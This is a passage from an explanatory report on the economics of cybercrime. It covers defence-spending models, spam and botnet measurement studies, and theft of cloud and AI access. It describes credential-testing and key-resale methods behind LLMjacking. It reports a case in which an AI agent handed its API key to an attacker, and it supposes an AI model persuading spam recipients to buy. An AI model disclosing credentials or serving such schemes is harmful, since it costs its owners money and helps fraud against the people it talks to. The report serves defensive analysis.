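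Most real cases lie in between. An attacker may have several methods, each with its own chance of working, and gain nothing by repeating any of them. The table shows the example firm's best level of spending when every method is free to try.

| Separate methods available | Best spending | Chance of a breach | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,740 | 27% | $4,480 |
| 2 | $2,420 | 39% | $6,330 |
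| 3 | $2,810 | 48% | $7,630 |
| 5 | $3,080 | 64% | $9,460 |
| 6 | $0 | almost 100% | $10,000 |

Protection is worth more when attackers have a few extra methods, but then one more makes it worthless. A firm therefore needs to know roughly how many independent ways in it has left open, which is different from how often it is attacked. A thousand identical phishing emails to one employee may amount to little more than one method, while the same email sent to a thousand employees comes much closer to a thousand, because somebody may be tired or in a hurry. An attack on an AI system can also fail once and then succeed unchanged, because the system's responses vary. Success rates from repeated attempts by AI worms in the laboratory are among the few direct measurements relevant here.

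Defenders can also benefit from repeated attempts if each one helps them find a weakness and they fix it for good. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) study this for AI systems in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. They assume that each remaining weakness has at least a probability ε of being found in every round of testing, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. The probability that any of N weaknesses survives t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 100 weaknesses and a 10% chance of finding each one per round, 73 rounds are enough to be 95% sure that none is left.

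The guarantee weakens if new weaknesses keep appearing, for example because the system accepts longer inputs. Each weakness still gets fixed eventually, but others may exist at any given moment, and an attacker who can search at little cost needs only one. The assumption that repairs last is also a strong one for AI systems, because further training can weaken safeguards that worked before, as Majumdar and Chavan point out.

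The zero in the table also depends on Ebel and Mitra's assumption that the firm can lose its $10,000 only once. That suits a stolen customer list, which a second thief can't make much more public, but not a cloud account that thieves can hijack every month. If ten separate attacks come in a year and each could cost $10,000, the fixed-threat formula puts the best spending at $7,660, more than four times the figure for one attack. In this case more attacks make protection more valuable, even though each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

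*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) extends the case of repeated losses to attacks that temporarily make others more likely, as happens when news of a flaw spreads. In one simulation, every attack sets off 0.6 further attacks on average. Those set off others in turn, and the long-run rate ends up 2.5 times what it would be without the effect. Protection also wears out as technology changes, so the defender has to keep paying for it. In the model, a firm does better if it raises spending as attacks arrive than if it sets one budget in advance. However, the model draws the outcome of each attack separately and takes the arrival of attacks as given, so attackers don't give up on a well-defended firm or try harder against a weak one.

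### Limiting the damage

A firm that can't tell whether retries are independent can still spend money to reduce the cost of a breach, for example by keeping backups, capping what each account may spend, or detecting intruders sooner.

Suppose that spending x thousand dollars on damage control divides the loss from a breach by x + 1. If attempts are free and independent, so that a breach is certain, the example firm should spend $2,160 on damage control, which cuts its total cost from $10,000 to $5,320. If failed attacks always fail again, it should spend about $960 on preventing breaches and the same on limiting them, for a total cost of $3,870, compared with $4,480 for prevention alone. Damage control lowers the total cost in both cases, but by much more in the first.

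Reducing the attacker's gain can also make deterrence affordable again. The attacker's decision depends on c/G, the ratio of the cost of an attempt to the gain, so halving the gain has the same effect as doubling the cost. If the firm cuts the thief's take from $10,000 to $5,000, the price of deterrence at $500 an attempt drops from $14,380 to $6,880. Not every measure reduces the take. A backup removes the reason to pay for a decryption key but doesn't stop a thief from selling the data.

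Majumdar and Chavan model a defender who can pay to find weaknesses before an attacker does or to repair the system faster after a break-in. Faster repair doesn't change the chance of a break-in but shortens the time the attacker has to profit from one, which lowers the return on searching for weaknesses. Depending on the costs, the defender does best to fund one, both or neither.

### Defences that attackers wear down

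Unlike the models so far, James Bono's *The Adversarial Discount* lets the attacker's investment in AI reduce the value of the defender's spending. The chance of a breach is the attacker's strength as a share of the combined strength of both sides. The attacker's AI raises the attacker's strength and, separately, makes each unit of the defender's AI less effective.

For a given level of attacker investment, Bono derives the defender's best response exactly. If the defender invests at all, the chance of a breach rises with the square root of the attacker's strength divided by the defender's effectiveness. Suppose a defender's best investment cuts the chance from 50% to 25%. If the attacker's AI then quadruples the strength of attacks and halves the effectiveness of defence, the best investment falls by about a third, and the chance of a breach rises to 71%. If it cuts effectiveness to a quarter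 instead, the best investment is zero. Bono's formula is very different from Ebel and Mitra's, but in both, spending collapses once attacks are strong enough.

Bono also proves that, when extra AI brings the attacker diminishing returns and doesn't wear defences down too quickly, there is at most one steady state in which both sides keep investing. If it is the only steady state, both sides reach it wherever they start. Investing late then leads the defender to the same steady state as investing early, but with more breaches on the way.

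His main result concerns organizations with many systems to protect, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. He compares how much one more unit of AI helps the attacker with how much it helps the defender. If a fixed team has to divide its attention among N systems, the ratio at the start of the contest is

R = (A/D) × N / (1 + γ(N − 1)),

where A is the effect of the attacker's first unit, D the effect of the defender's first unit with only one system to watch, and γ the extent to which a warning on one system helps detect attacks on the others. Above 1, the attacker gets more from an extra unit. The table assumes that A/D is 0.2.

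| Systems | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.05 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.83 | 0.40 | 0.2 |

Connecting the warnings even slightly removes most of the disadvantage of being large. But this result assumes that the team must divide its attention among the systems. If automated tools can watch each new system as well as the first, the ratio doesn't rise with the number of systems. The ratio also measures only the effect of one more unit, so a defender with a ratio below 1 can still suffer many breaches. Linked warnings can't prevent a break-in through a trusted supplier, although they may help catch what the intruder does next.

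Bono then conjectures that firms together spend too much on their own defences and too little on detecting attacks jointly, since no single firm can see patterns that show up only across many. He bases this on general reasoning about shared goods, not on a model with many defenders. Each half of the conjecture has an older literature behind it.

### When firms push attackers onto each other

The argument that firms overspend on security starts with a thief who will rob only one of two similar firms. Each stands to lose $10,000, so each has an expected loss of $5,000. If one visibly spends $3,000 on security, the thief robs the other, and the first firm has an expected saving of $2,000. The other firm then spends the same amount, the thief again chooses at random, and both firms have spent $3,000 without reducing their expected losses.

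Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar analysed this kind of effect in *Network Security and Contagion* (2016). According to Bono, their work shows that strategic targeting can reverse the usual finding that firms invest too little in security. Whether it does depends on how one firm's choice affects the others.

This argument applies only if the attacker has to choose between targets. If attacking the second firm costs nothing extra, the thief in the example robs both, and one firm's protection doesn't divert the thief to the other. The cheaper each additional target becomes, the weaker the case that firms overspend on private defence. That case should be strongest for expensive, hands-on attacks on rich targets.

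### Free riding and contagion

The argument that defenders underspend is stronger when attacks are cheap. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* classifies situations by how individual efforts combine. In the total-effort case, only the sum matters, as with a jointly funded detection service. Suppose two firms share such a service, and the chance of a breach that hits both is 0.75/(z + 1), where z is their combined spending in thousands of dollars. The small firm would lose $10,000 and the large one $20,000. If each considered only its own loss, the small firm would want total spending of $1,740 and the large one $2,870. The large firm therefore pays the full $2,870 and the small one pays nothing, although the best total for the pair is $3,740.

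Adding members widens the gap. With ten identical firms that would each lose $10,000, total spending stays at $1,740 because no firm has a reason to add to it, but the best total for the group rises to $7,660.

Other systems are only as strong as their weakest link. If intruders can enter a shared network through any member, the member with the least to gain from security sets the level for everyone, and the rest have no reason to do better. Varian found that such systems become less reliable as they add members whose costs differ, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom protection is expensive. If all members are identical, the best outcome for each is also best for the group.

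He also briefly sketched a model that includes an attacker, in which the side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit prevails. If attacks are free, the attacker's ratio is zero, so the defender would have to make the maximum effort, which is the opposite of Ebel and Mitra's advice. The sketch is a weak guide here because, under the diminishing returns he assumes for defence, an attacker would do best to make either no effort or the maximum effort, not the intermediate effort he describes.

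Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, studied risks that reach one party through another, starting with airlines that accept luggage from each other. They found that when the parties are identical, there are often two stable outcomes, in which either everybody invests in protection or nobody does.

In one example, four firms have connected networks, and a breach costs a firm $100,000. Each firm has a 20% chance of being breached directly, which it can eliminate by spending $15,000 on protection. Each unprotected partner also has a 10% chance of passing on a breach, which the firm's own protection doesn't stop. The firm loses the $100,000 only once, even if breaches could come from several sources, so protection is worth less when a partner might cause the loss anyway.

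| Unprotected partners | What protection saves the firm | Worth $15,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | yes |
| 1 | $18,000 | yes |
| 2 | $16,200 | yes |
| 3 | $14,580 | no |

If all four protect themselves, each pays $15,000 and none wants to stop. If none does, each expects to lose about $41,700, but none wants to be the first to pay. As with the attacker who has six free methods, closing one way in is worth little when several others stay open.

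If somebody persuades or pays one of the four to protect itself, each of the others has only two unprotected partners, and protection becomes worth buying for the other three. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) works out the conditions for such tipping when the parties differ, and includes computer networks among the cases it covers. In a working-paper version of the earlier article, Kunreuther and Heal warned that insurance and liability won't necessarily produce the efficient outcome, and looked instead to regulation, taxes or coordination through trade associations.

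Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, added outsiders' losses to the 2002 model. They showed that the best level of spending for society exceeds the best level for the firm by at most 37% of the expected loss to outsiders.

Suppose a breach of the example firm costs outsiders $30,000 on top of the firm's own $10,000. The firm still spends $1,740, but the best amount for everyone together is $4,480. The increase of $2,740 is well within the limit, which is about $8,300 here. Spending the extra money would leave the firm $1,370 worse off and save outsiders $4,110. A firm has no reason to do that unless someone gives it an incentive, and providing one is among the purposes of liability law.

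This gap is larger when captured machines are used to attack others. Suppose each captured machine leads on average to the capture of m others, and each capture costs its owner $10,000. If m is below 1, the chain dies out after an average of m/(1 − m) further victims. The table gives the resulting loss to outsiders and the spending that is best for everyone together, holding the defences of the other machines fixed.

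| Further machines captured by each (m) | Loss to outsiders | Best spending for everyone | What the owner spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,740 | $1,740 |
| 0.5 | $10,000 | $2,870 | $1,740 |
| 0.75 | $30,000 | $4,480 | $1,740 |
| 0.9 | $90,000 | $7,660 | $1,740 |

The owner's figure never changes, because none of the later losses fall on the owner. The middle column climbs steeply as m, the average number of further captures, approaches 1. At that point an attack starts to sustain itself and the formula stops working, since only the number of vulnerable machines limits the damage. If all the owners spent more, m would fall, so the right amount for each to spend would be lower than the table suggests. Because that amount depends on m, m is one of the most useful things to measure about a real attack.

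## Spam and botnets measured from the inside

It is hard to tell from the outside how many other machines each captured machine captures. Computer scientists in California got a partial answer in 2008 by joining Storm, a botnet that spread by email and also sent spam for money. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) followed about 470 million of Storm's emails and counted the resulting sales and infections. Teams with some of the same members later traced the payments behind spam and studied the market in hijacked computers. Together, these studies provide figures for several quantities in the models, such as the cost of an attempt and its chance of success. They describe the business as it was between 2008 and 2011.

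### How the researchers joined the botnet

Most machines in Storm were "workers", which requested instructions and sent the spam. A few master servers, probably run by the botnet's owners, issued the instructions. Hijacked machines called "proxies" passed messages between the workers and the master servers. Storm turned a newly infected machine into a proxy whenever outside computers could reach it, so the researchers infected eight of their own virtual machines. During the study, 75,869 workers connected to them.

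The researchers then edited the orders on their way through, replacing the links in the spam with links to their own copies of the advertised sites. One was an online pharmacy selling mainly "male-enhancement" drugs. The copy let visitors fill a basket but showed an error when they tried to check out, and the researchers counted each attempt as a sale. The other site offered software for viewing an electronic postcard. The real site's software infected the visitor's computer, while the copy supplied a harmless program that sent one message back to the researchers and stopped. People got the same spam they would have got anyway, except that some of the links led to the harmless copies.

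| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Sales or infections | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Addresses per sale or infection | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

About one in 376 visitors to the pharmacy site tried to buy something, while one in 12 visitors to the postcard site ran the program. These counts exclude security companies' automated visitors, which made 87% of the page requests at the pharmacy site.

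Most visitors probably used poorly protected mail systems. Of the pharmacy emails that Storm sent to the researchers' own Gmail test accounts, about one in 15,000 reached the inbox. If every provider had filtered that well, only about 24,000 of the 348 million emails would have got through, and nearly half of those would have had to lead to a visit to account for the visits recorded. The researchers found many small mail domains that seemed to have no effective protection.

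In the first postcard campaign, 17,639 workers produced 316 infections, or one for every 56 workers. The April Fool campaign produced one for every 16. These ratios understate how many machines each worker recruited in its lifetime, because a worker stayed connected to the researchers' proxies for only 40 minutes on average and could recruit through others later. Kanich and colleagues estimated that the whole botnet could gain 3,500 to 8,500 machines a day. Whether the botnet was growing also depends on how fast owners cleaned up their computers, which the study didn't measure.

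### What the spam earned

The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's workers, which implies roughly $7,000 a day for the whole pharmacy campaign, and $3.5 million a year if Storm had sent continuously. The daily estimate is hundreds of times lower than the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that an IBM security specialist had been widely quoted as saying Storm's spam made.

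The annual revenue estimate is still rough. With only 28 sales, chance alone could easily have produced anything from about 19 to 40, which would put annual revenue between $2.4 million and $5 million. Some buyers' cards might have been declined, and some customers might have bought again. Kanich and colleagues warned other researchers not to apply their rates to other campaigns. Herley's comparison of mass and targeted attackers, which starts from this campaign, is therefore less precise than its numbers look.

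Shops that used spam usually paid the sender a commission, which the researchers put at 40% to 50%. At 50%, the sender would have earned about $1,370 from the campaign, or $3.93 per million emails. Commercial spammers reportedly charged just under $80 per million, so hiring one would have cost nearly $28,000. The campaign could therefore make money only for someone who controlled a botnet and could send email almost for free.

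The researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably selling the drugs themselves. The pharmacy emails and the recruiting emails went to almost the same mix of mail domains, and both target lists included addresses copied from infected computers. Smaller campaigns on the same botnet showed neither pattern and may have been paid jobs for outsiders. If the operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, their main expense was labour, which the researchers guessed at two or three good programmers.

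If Storm's operators could have rented out the same capacity for $28,000, they gave up that amount to earn $1,370. There probably weren't enough customers at $80 per million messages, though the operators may have made a bad decision. Kanich and colleagues thought the market for hired spam was still too small for competition to push prices down. A quoted price measures an attacker's opportunity cost only if somebody would buy one more unit at that price.

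Hired spam also looks expensive per visitor. At $80 per million messages, each visit to the pharmacy would have cost $2.64. Fortune's *Why email spam is on the decline* (2013) cites a later estimate by the security company Kaspersky of $4.45 per click for spam, against about 10 cents for a Facebook advertisement. Spam's share of all email fell to 72.1% in 2012, the lowest in five years, which Kaspersky attributed partly to the growth of legal online advertising. Sellers of counterfeit drugs presumably found it harder than others to switch to legal advertising.

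### The business behind the spam

Spammers who work on commission need others to run the shop, take payment and ship the goods. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced this whole chain. Between August and October 2010, the researchers collected nearly 970 million web addresses from spam, using seven outside sources and botnet programs running on their own machines. Their software visited enough sites to account for 98% of those addresses. They grouped the pages by similarity and found 45 sales programs for medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and software.

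The researchers tried to place 120 orders to find out which banks received the money. They used prepaid Visa cards, ordered only products they could legally buy, and paid no program more than $277. Banks authorized 76 of the orders, 56 went through, and 49 arrived. The tablets came mostly from India and the watches from China.

The 76 authorized orders went through only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for the programs advertised in more than 95% of the spam, and one of them, in Azerbaijan, handled payments for over 60%. Spammers could register a new web domain for less than a dollar and choose from thousands of hosting companies, but a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange and required a bank willing to accept high-risk business. Getting paid was therefore the bottleneck. A later section covers what happened when banks and card companies acted on this.

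The sales programs were concentrated too, with four accounting for about 73% of the spam in the sample and the largest, RX-Promotion, for a quarter. These shares show whose products spammers advertised most, but not who made the most money, since a heavily advertised shop may sell little. Levchenko and colleagues didn't see anyone's accounts. They also had to assume that all of a program's sites used the same bank, although their repeat purchases turned up only two exceptions. The study didn't cover pornography or gambling, two other large categories of spam.

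### The price of an infected machine

Botnet operators can also make money by selling access to infected machines. In the pay-per-install trade, customers pay a service to put their software on other people's computers, and the service often pays suppliers, called affiliates, to infect the machines. Caballero and colleagues wrote programs that imitated the services' software and repeatedly requested whatever the services were installing that day. They made the requests from 15 countries because customers could choose where their victims lived. In six months they collected more than a million downloads, containing 9,153 different programs. These included at least 12 of the 20 most common families of malicious software at the time, so a large part of the criminal industry seems to have bought access to machines this way.

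The prices in the first three rows below come from the services' own advertisements. The two from Levchenko and colleagues are rough market prices quoted in a footnote.

| Machines | Price per thousand | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | $100–180 | Caballero and colleagues |
| Other European countries | $20–160 | Caballero and colleagues |
| Rest of the world | under $10 | Caballero and colleagues |
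| Western countries | about $200 | Levchenko and colleagues |
| Asia | $5–10 | Levchenko and colleagues |

These prices give an estimate of the opportunity cost of losing stolen machines. Suppose an attacker floods a website with traffic from 10,000 American machines, and the owners of a tenth of them notice and clean them up. The attacker has lost 1,000 machines worth $100 to $180. Losing all 10,000 would cost $1,000 to $1,800, or under $100 for machines from the cheapest countries.

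The price of an infected machine depends on what buyers can do with it. Fake antivirus software was mostly installed on machines in Europe and the United States, where its sellers could write in the local language and take payment. One click-fraud program was installed only on American machines. Rustock, a large spam botnet, ran on machines everywhere, since sending spam requires little more than an internet address that no one has blocked yet. An attack that needs only connections can therefore use the cheapest machines, which cost less than a cent each.

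Some affiliates also bought machines from one service and apparently resold them to another that paid more. Caballero and colleagues could only guess at the motive, but the practice suggests the advertised prices reflected real transactions.

A seller can earn more than the list price from a machine, though, because the services sold the same machine repeatedly. In one test, a single installation program led to at least ten others within ten minutes. If a customer had paid for each, the machine would have earned several times the price in the table. An attacker who makes a machine unusable gives up all of that income.

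A million of Storm's postcard emails infected four to six machines, which together would have been worth at most about a dollar at the 2011 prices. Hiring commercial spammers to send the emails, at $80 per million, would have cost between $14 and $21 per infected machine. Anyone selling installs for 18 cents must have had a much cheaper method, such as hiding malicious software in popular downloads or exploiting browser flaws.

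A legal or semi-legal version of the trade was larger. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* examined four networks that bundle unwanted programs, such as advertising software, with other downloads. The programs' makers paid 10 cents to $1.50 for each installation. The networks drove more than 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware did. These payments didn't buy full control of a computer, so they aren't evidence of whether the price of infected machines rose after 2011.

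### What everyone else pays

Rao and Reiley found that spam has a victim-to-attacker cost ratio of roughly 100, meaning that victims and others lose $100 for every dollar spammers earn. They took the earnings largely from infiltration studies like the ones above. For the losses, they rejected the often-used figure of $50 billion a year and noted that their own lower estimate would be much higher if firms hadn't invested in filters.

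That ratio uses the combined revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertise. If spammers kept 30% to 50% of sales as commission, the range Levchenko and colleagues give, they earned $60 million to $100 million, and the loss for each dollar they earned was $200 to $330. Either ratio is defensible, but a comparison with another crime has to count the income of people in equivalent roles for both crimes.

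An industry estimate from 2008 put worldwide spam at 120 billion messages a day. At that volume, Rao and Reiley's revenue figure of $200 million a year works out at $4.57 per million messages, close to the $7.86 of gross sales per million in the Storm study. Because they relied on such studies for their figure, this agreement isn't independent confirmation. The cost to Americans alone would be about $460 per million messages, or roughly a twentieth of a cent each.

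The ratio is also an average, so shutting down a spammer who earns $1 million wouldn't save $100 million. Mail providers would still need nearly all of their filters, and could spend less on stopping spam only if it fell much further.

Ross Anderson and colleagues made a similar comparison for many kinds of crime in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012). They separated what criminals earn from three costs to others. Direct losses, such as stolen money and the time spent recovering an account, fall on the victim. Indirect losses fall on society, for example when people stop trusting online banking. Defence costs include filters, antivirus software and policing. For spam, the direct losses are small and most of the money goes on defence. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the botnet behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably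 spent more than $1 billion preventing spam.

If the other two-thirds of spam was equally profitable, botnet owners earned about $8 million in total, and prevention alone cost over 120 times as much. This ratio is close to Rao and Reiley's, but partly by coincidence. Anderson and colleagues counted only botnet owners' income and the cost of prevention, so both of their figures are far smaller than Rao and Reiley's.

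*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* returned to the question in 2019, when about half of all property crime was online. New kinds of computer crime still cost the typical citizen only tens of cents a year in direct losses, while payment fraud cost tens of dollars. Defending against both cost tens of dollars more. Like the earlier paper, it recommended spending less on protection in advance and more on catching the criminals. The case for this is strongest where a few gangs cause most of the harm, as seems to have been true of spam.

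### Hijacked gadgets and home connections

In most of these studies the hijacked machines were personal computers. Later botnets used cameras, video recorders and home routers, whose owners rarely look at them. In September 2016 one such botnet, Mirai, flooded the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with traffic. Researchers at Berkeley estimated in *rIoT* (2018) that the attack cost the owners of the roughly 24,000 devices involved about $324,000 in extra electricity and bandwidth, or $13.50 per device. Using the same method, they estimated that Mirai's later attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, cost device owners about $115,000.

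The $13.50 loss is far larger than the 10 to 18 cents that an American computer sold for in 2011. The comparison is loose because the machines and years differ, and because almost all of the $13.50 is bandwidth. Owners who pay a flat monthly fee wouldn't see that cost on their bills, and their internet providers would bear it instead.

Aisuru, a botnet of home devices, sent a flood of nearly 30 trillion bits per second in autumn 2025, a record at the time. Krebs reported that October that much of its traffic came from customers of large American providers, including AT&T, Comcast and Verizon. The outgoing traffic was heavy enough to slow service for neighbouring customers. Providers have traditionally built their defences against incoming floods, but outgoing floods can overload the same equipment.

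Estimates of Aisuru's size ranged from about 300,000 devices to between one and four million. To produce the record flood, each device would have had to send about 100 megabits per second if there were 300,000 of them, or about seven if there were four million. Most home connections can upload at seven megabits per second, but many can't reach 100. Calculating the ratio of victims' costs to the operators' income would require a reliable device count, the provider's cost of carrying the traffic and the operators' income, none of which is public in any detail.

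Botnet operators can also use infected devices more quietly than in flooding attacks, by renting them to residential proxy networks. These networks sell access to home internet connections, so that a customer's traffic seems to come from an ordinary household. Some of the people who share their connections have agreed to it, and others don't know. Krebs reported in late October 2025 that Aisuru's operators had begun renting devices to such networks. In January 2026 he described Kimwolf, a related botnet of more than two million devices, mostly cheap Android television boxes, which had spread through the proxy networks. Like the pay-per-install price, proxy rent gives operators a reason to capture more devices and not to waste them on noisy attacks.

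### If software handles the follow-up

The Storm campaign needed no human work on individual customers. The operators wrote one set of templates, the botnet sent the emails, and the website took the orders. Nobody talked to the 10,494 visitors who left without trying to buy, because $2,732 in sales was too little to pay anyone to do it.

An AI model that could answer questions and press for a sale would cost money only for people who had already clicked. At 5 cents per visitor, it would cost $526 for the whole campaign. If it persuaded one in a hundred of the visitors who had left without buying, it would add 105 sales and about $10,000 in revenue. Sending the emails would cost the same as before and the yield per email would still be tiny, but the campaign would bring in almost five times its original revenue.

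Even then, a spammer who had to hire a botnet at $80 per million emails would lose money. To break even, the spammer would need about one visitor in 18 to buy something. The gain would go mainly to people who already controlled botnets, at least until cheaper senders appeared.

Nobody in these studies tested anything like this, so the one-in-a-hundred figure is only an assumption. The 2008 measurements show how few people bought from a fixed web page after a generic email. They are weak evidence of how many would buy, or hand over a password, after a conversation. Repeating the Storm experiment with automated replies would help answer that, but the researchers would have to persuade people by conversation instead of only redirecting links, which is harder to justify ethically.

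## Stolen computing power: what victims are billed and what thieves earn

A spammer could run an AI model on somebody else's account to automate conversations with customers. Cloud companies charge for computers by the hour, and AI companies mostly charge by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. Because victims are billed for the stolen use, their losses are easier to measure than losses from spam or botnets, but the thief's income is usually harder to find.

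### Mining on other people's machines

Cryptojackers mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, and their earnings can sometimes be estimated from payment records. Miners lend computing power to the network that records a cryptocurrency's transactions, and receive new coins in return. Most join a pool, which divides the coins according to each member's work, and some pools publish what they pay into each wallet. For *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (2019), Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil took wallet addresses from malicious mining programs and looked up the payments. They linked more than 4% of all Monero, a currency that ordinary processors can still mine, to illicit mining, and found that some campaigns had earned millions of dollars. Huang and colleagues had already used Bitcoin's public ledger in *Botcoin* (2014) to estimate what several botnets earned. Victims'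 losses, mostly electricity and slower machines, are much harder to add up.

When thieves use a rented cloud machine, the victim's loss is the rental charge. In a 2022 threat report, Sysdig attributed about $8,100 of mined coins to a group called TeamTNT. It estimated, without adding up actual invoices, that the victims' cloud bills came to $430,000, or about $53 for every dollar mined.

The gap is so wide because the victim pays the retail price for a machine that is badly suited to mining. That price covers hardware, buildings, staff, the provider's profit and the option to stop renting at any time. Miners earn coins in proportion to the work their machines do, so a rented machine earns no more than an equally fast one in a shed with cheap electricity. At Sysdig's ratio, a machine that rents for $1 an hour mines about 2 cents' worth of coins an hour, which is worthwhile only for someone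 who isn't paying the rent.

The thief's income is easily confused with the victim's loss. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes an intruder who used stolen credentials in January 2026 to start machines that mined cryptocurrency in an American technology company's cloud account. The intruder sent thousands of automated requests across several regions and changed settings to stop the company from shutting the machines down. The intruder's wallet had received 88.89 Monero, worth about $41,000. This sum is what the thief earned, possibly from several victims, though CrowdStrike cited it as evidence of the damage.

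The same report also puts the cost of hijacked computing at $10,000 to more than $100,000. At TeamTNT's ratio of $53 in victim costs per dollar mined, mining $41,000 would have cost about $2.2 million. Either the wallet collected from many victims or this thief mined far more efficiently than TeamTNT. The thief did use some discounted spare capacity, which would lower the ratio.

### How stolen AI access reaches buyers

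*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes one of the first known thefts of AI access for resale. The attackers stole cloud credentials from a server with an unpatched flaw. They tested the credentials by deliberately sending the AI service an invalid request, for a reply of minus one tokens. If the resulting error was about the number rather than about access, the account could use the model. The test generated no text, so the owner had little reason to notice it.

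Sellers put many stolen credentials behind a reverse proxy, a server that passes customers' requests on to the AI companies. Customers never see the credentials, so they can't copy them, and the seller can replace any that an owner cancels. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) found that about 95% of the requests it examined from people using stolen access were for role-play, most of it sexual. Sysdig also found a student in Russia, where sanctions restrict access, using a stolen account for a university project.

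Some sellers charge by use. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) investigated the marketplace silver.inc for the security company Pillar. It resold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the list price. If the victims pay the list price, each dollar of sales costs them between $1.67 and $2.50.

Other sellers charge a flat fee. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) found a proxy that cost $30 for 30 days. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, describes Jet Night, which offers unlimited use for about $60 a month and which Google believes runs on stolen keys. These buyers pay nothing for extra use, so they have no reason to limit it, and the victims' bills can be many times the seller's income.

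Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports discounts of 70% to 90% on ordinary subscriptions. Some of this trade uses fake sign-ups instead of hijacked accounts, and in those cases the AI company presumably bears the loss and no customer is billed.

### Where $46,000 a day comes from

The most quoted figure for a victim's loss is $46,000 a day, which Brucato gave in an article as a worst case. At the time, the initial limits on Amazon's AI service allowed a customer to process up to 500,000 tokens a minute in each region. Claude 2 cost $0.008 per thousand input tokens and $0.024 per thousand output tokens, and Brucato used the average, $0.016. One region at full use therefore cost $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day, and four regions cost $46,080.

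The $46,080 figure was calculated, and no victim had received such a bill. The attackers in Brucato's case ran no real queries while they were testing credentials. To reach $46,080, a thief would need enough customers to keep the account at its limit day and night in four regions, with output making up half of the tokens. If only a tenth were output, the same traffic would cost $27,648.

The figure is a maximum for one account with the initial limits and 2024 prices. A large customer could have higher limits, and newer models could cost more. In September 2024, Sysdig raised the figure to more than $100,000 a day because Claude 3 Opus might cost two to three times as much. The use it observed was far lower. Attackers usually sent hundreds of requests a day over several months, and about 61,000 of the roughly 85,000 total came in a single three-hour burst.

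### Bills from 2026

By 2026, some real bills had reached the level of Brucato's worst case. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* reports on three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on Google's services. On 11 and 12 February, somebody used their key to run up $82,314 in charges. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia reports that the developers said Google had not offered to reduce the charge.

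METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI models, lost $600,000 of AI credits over three weeks after a theft in March. Woollacott (2026) explains in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* that a researcher had put an app for running AI agents on a public server, and a flaw in the app silently turned off the login. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its key, and the agent handed it over. An AI company had given METR the credits for free, so there was "no natural token spend ceiling", as METR put it in The Stack's *How a vibe-coded app let hackers use $600k worth of AI tokens*.

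In June, a family tyre shop in Brazil received a bill of about $14,000. According to a relative's post on Google's developer forum, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a key created for Google Maps had also become valid for Google's AI models without warning.

The largest sums come from Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. In some of these cases, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, according to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026). David adds that some victims' total charges reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access.

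| Case | Cost of the stolen use | Duration | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in Mexico, February | $82,314 | 2 days | $41,000 |
| METR, March | $600,000 | 3 weeks | $29,000 |
| Tyre shop in Brazil, June | $14,000 | unknown | unknown |
| Worst days in Mandiant's cases | over $100,000 | 1 day | over $100,000 |

These bills are probably not typical. People write to forums when a bill could ruin them, and firms call in Mandiant for serious incidents. Someone who loses $40 is more likely to replace the key without reporting the theft. The typical theft may be quite small, but nobody has published a representative sample.

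The loss depends as much on how long the theft lasts as on how fast the charges grow. If METR had noticed after two days, the loss at the same average rate would have been about $57,000. The poster from Brazil said billing data took ten hours to appear. At the Mexican developers' rate, a thief could run up another $17,000 in charges in that time, so an alert based on billing data may come too late.

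A limit that blocks requests as they arrive works better. A cap of $500 a month would have easily covered the Mexican developers' usual $180 and kept the loss under $500. It would also have made the key nearly worthless to a thief, which in Ebel and Mitra's model makes theft cheaper to deter. This report later covers who is liable for the bill when there is no such cap.

### What one seller earned

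Comparing the victims' loss with the thief's income requires both figures for the same operation, and the $30 proxy that Sysdig found comes closest to providing them. Its public statistics page covered about 4.6 days, during which customers sent 132,651 requests and used 2.2 billion tokens. The page listed a cost of $21,868, which counted every token as input. Sysdig assumed equal amounts of input and output and got $49,596.

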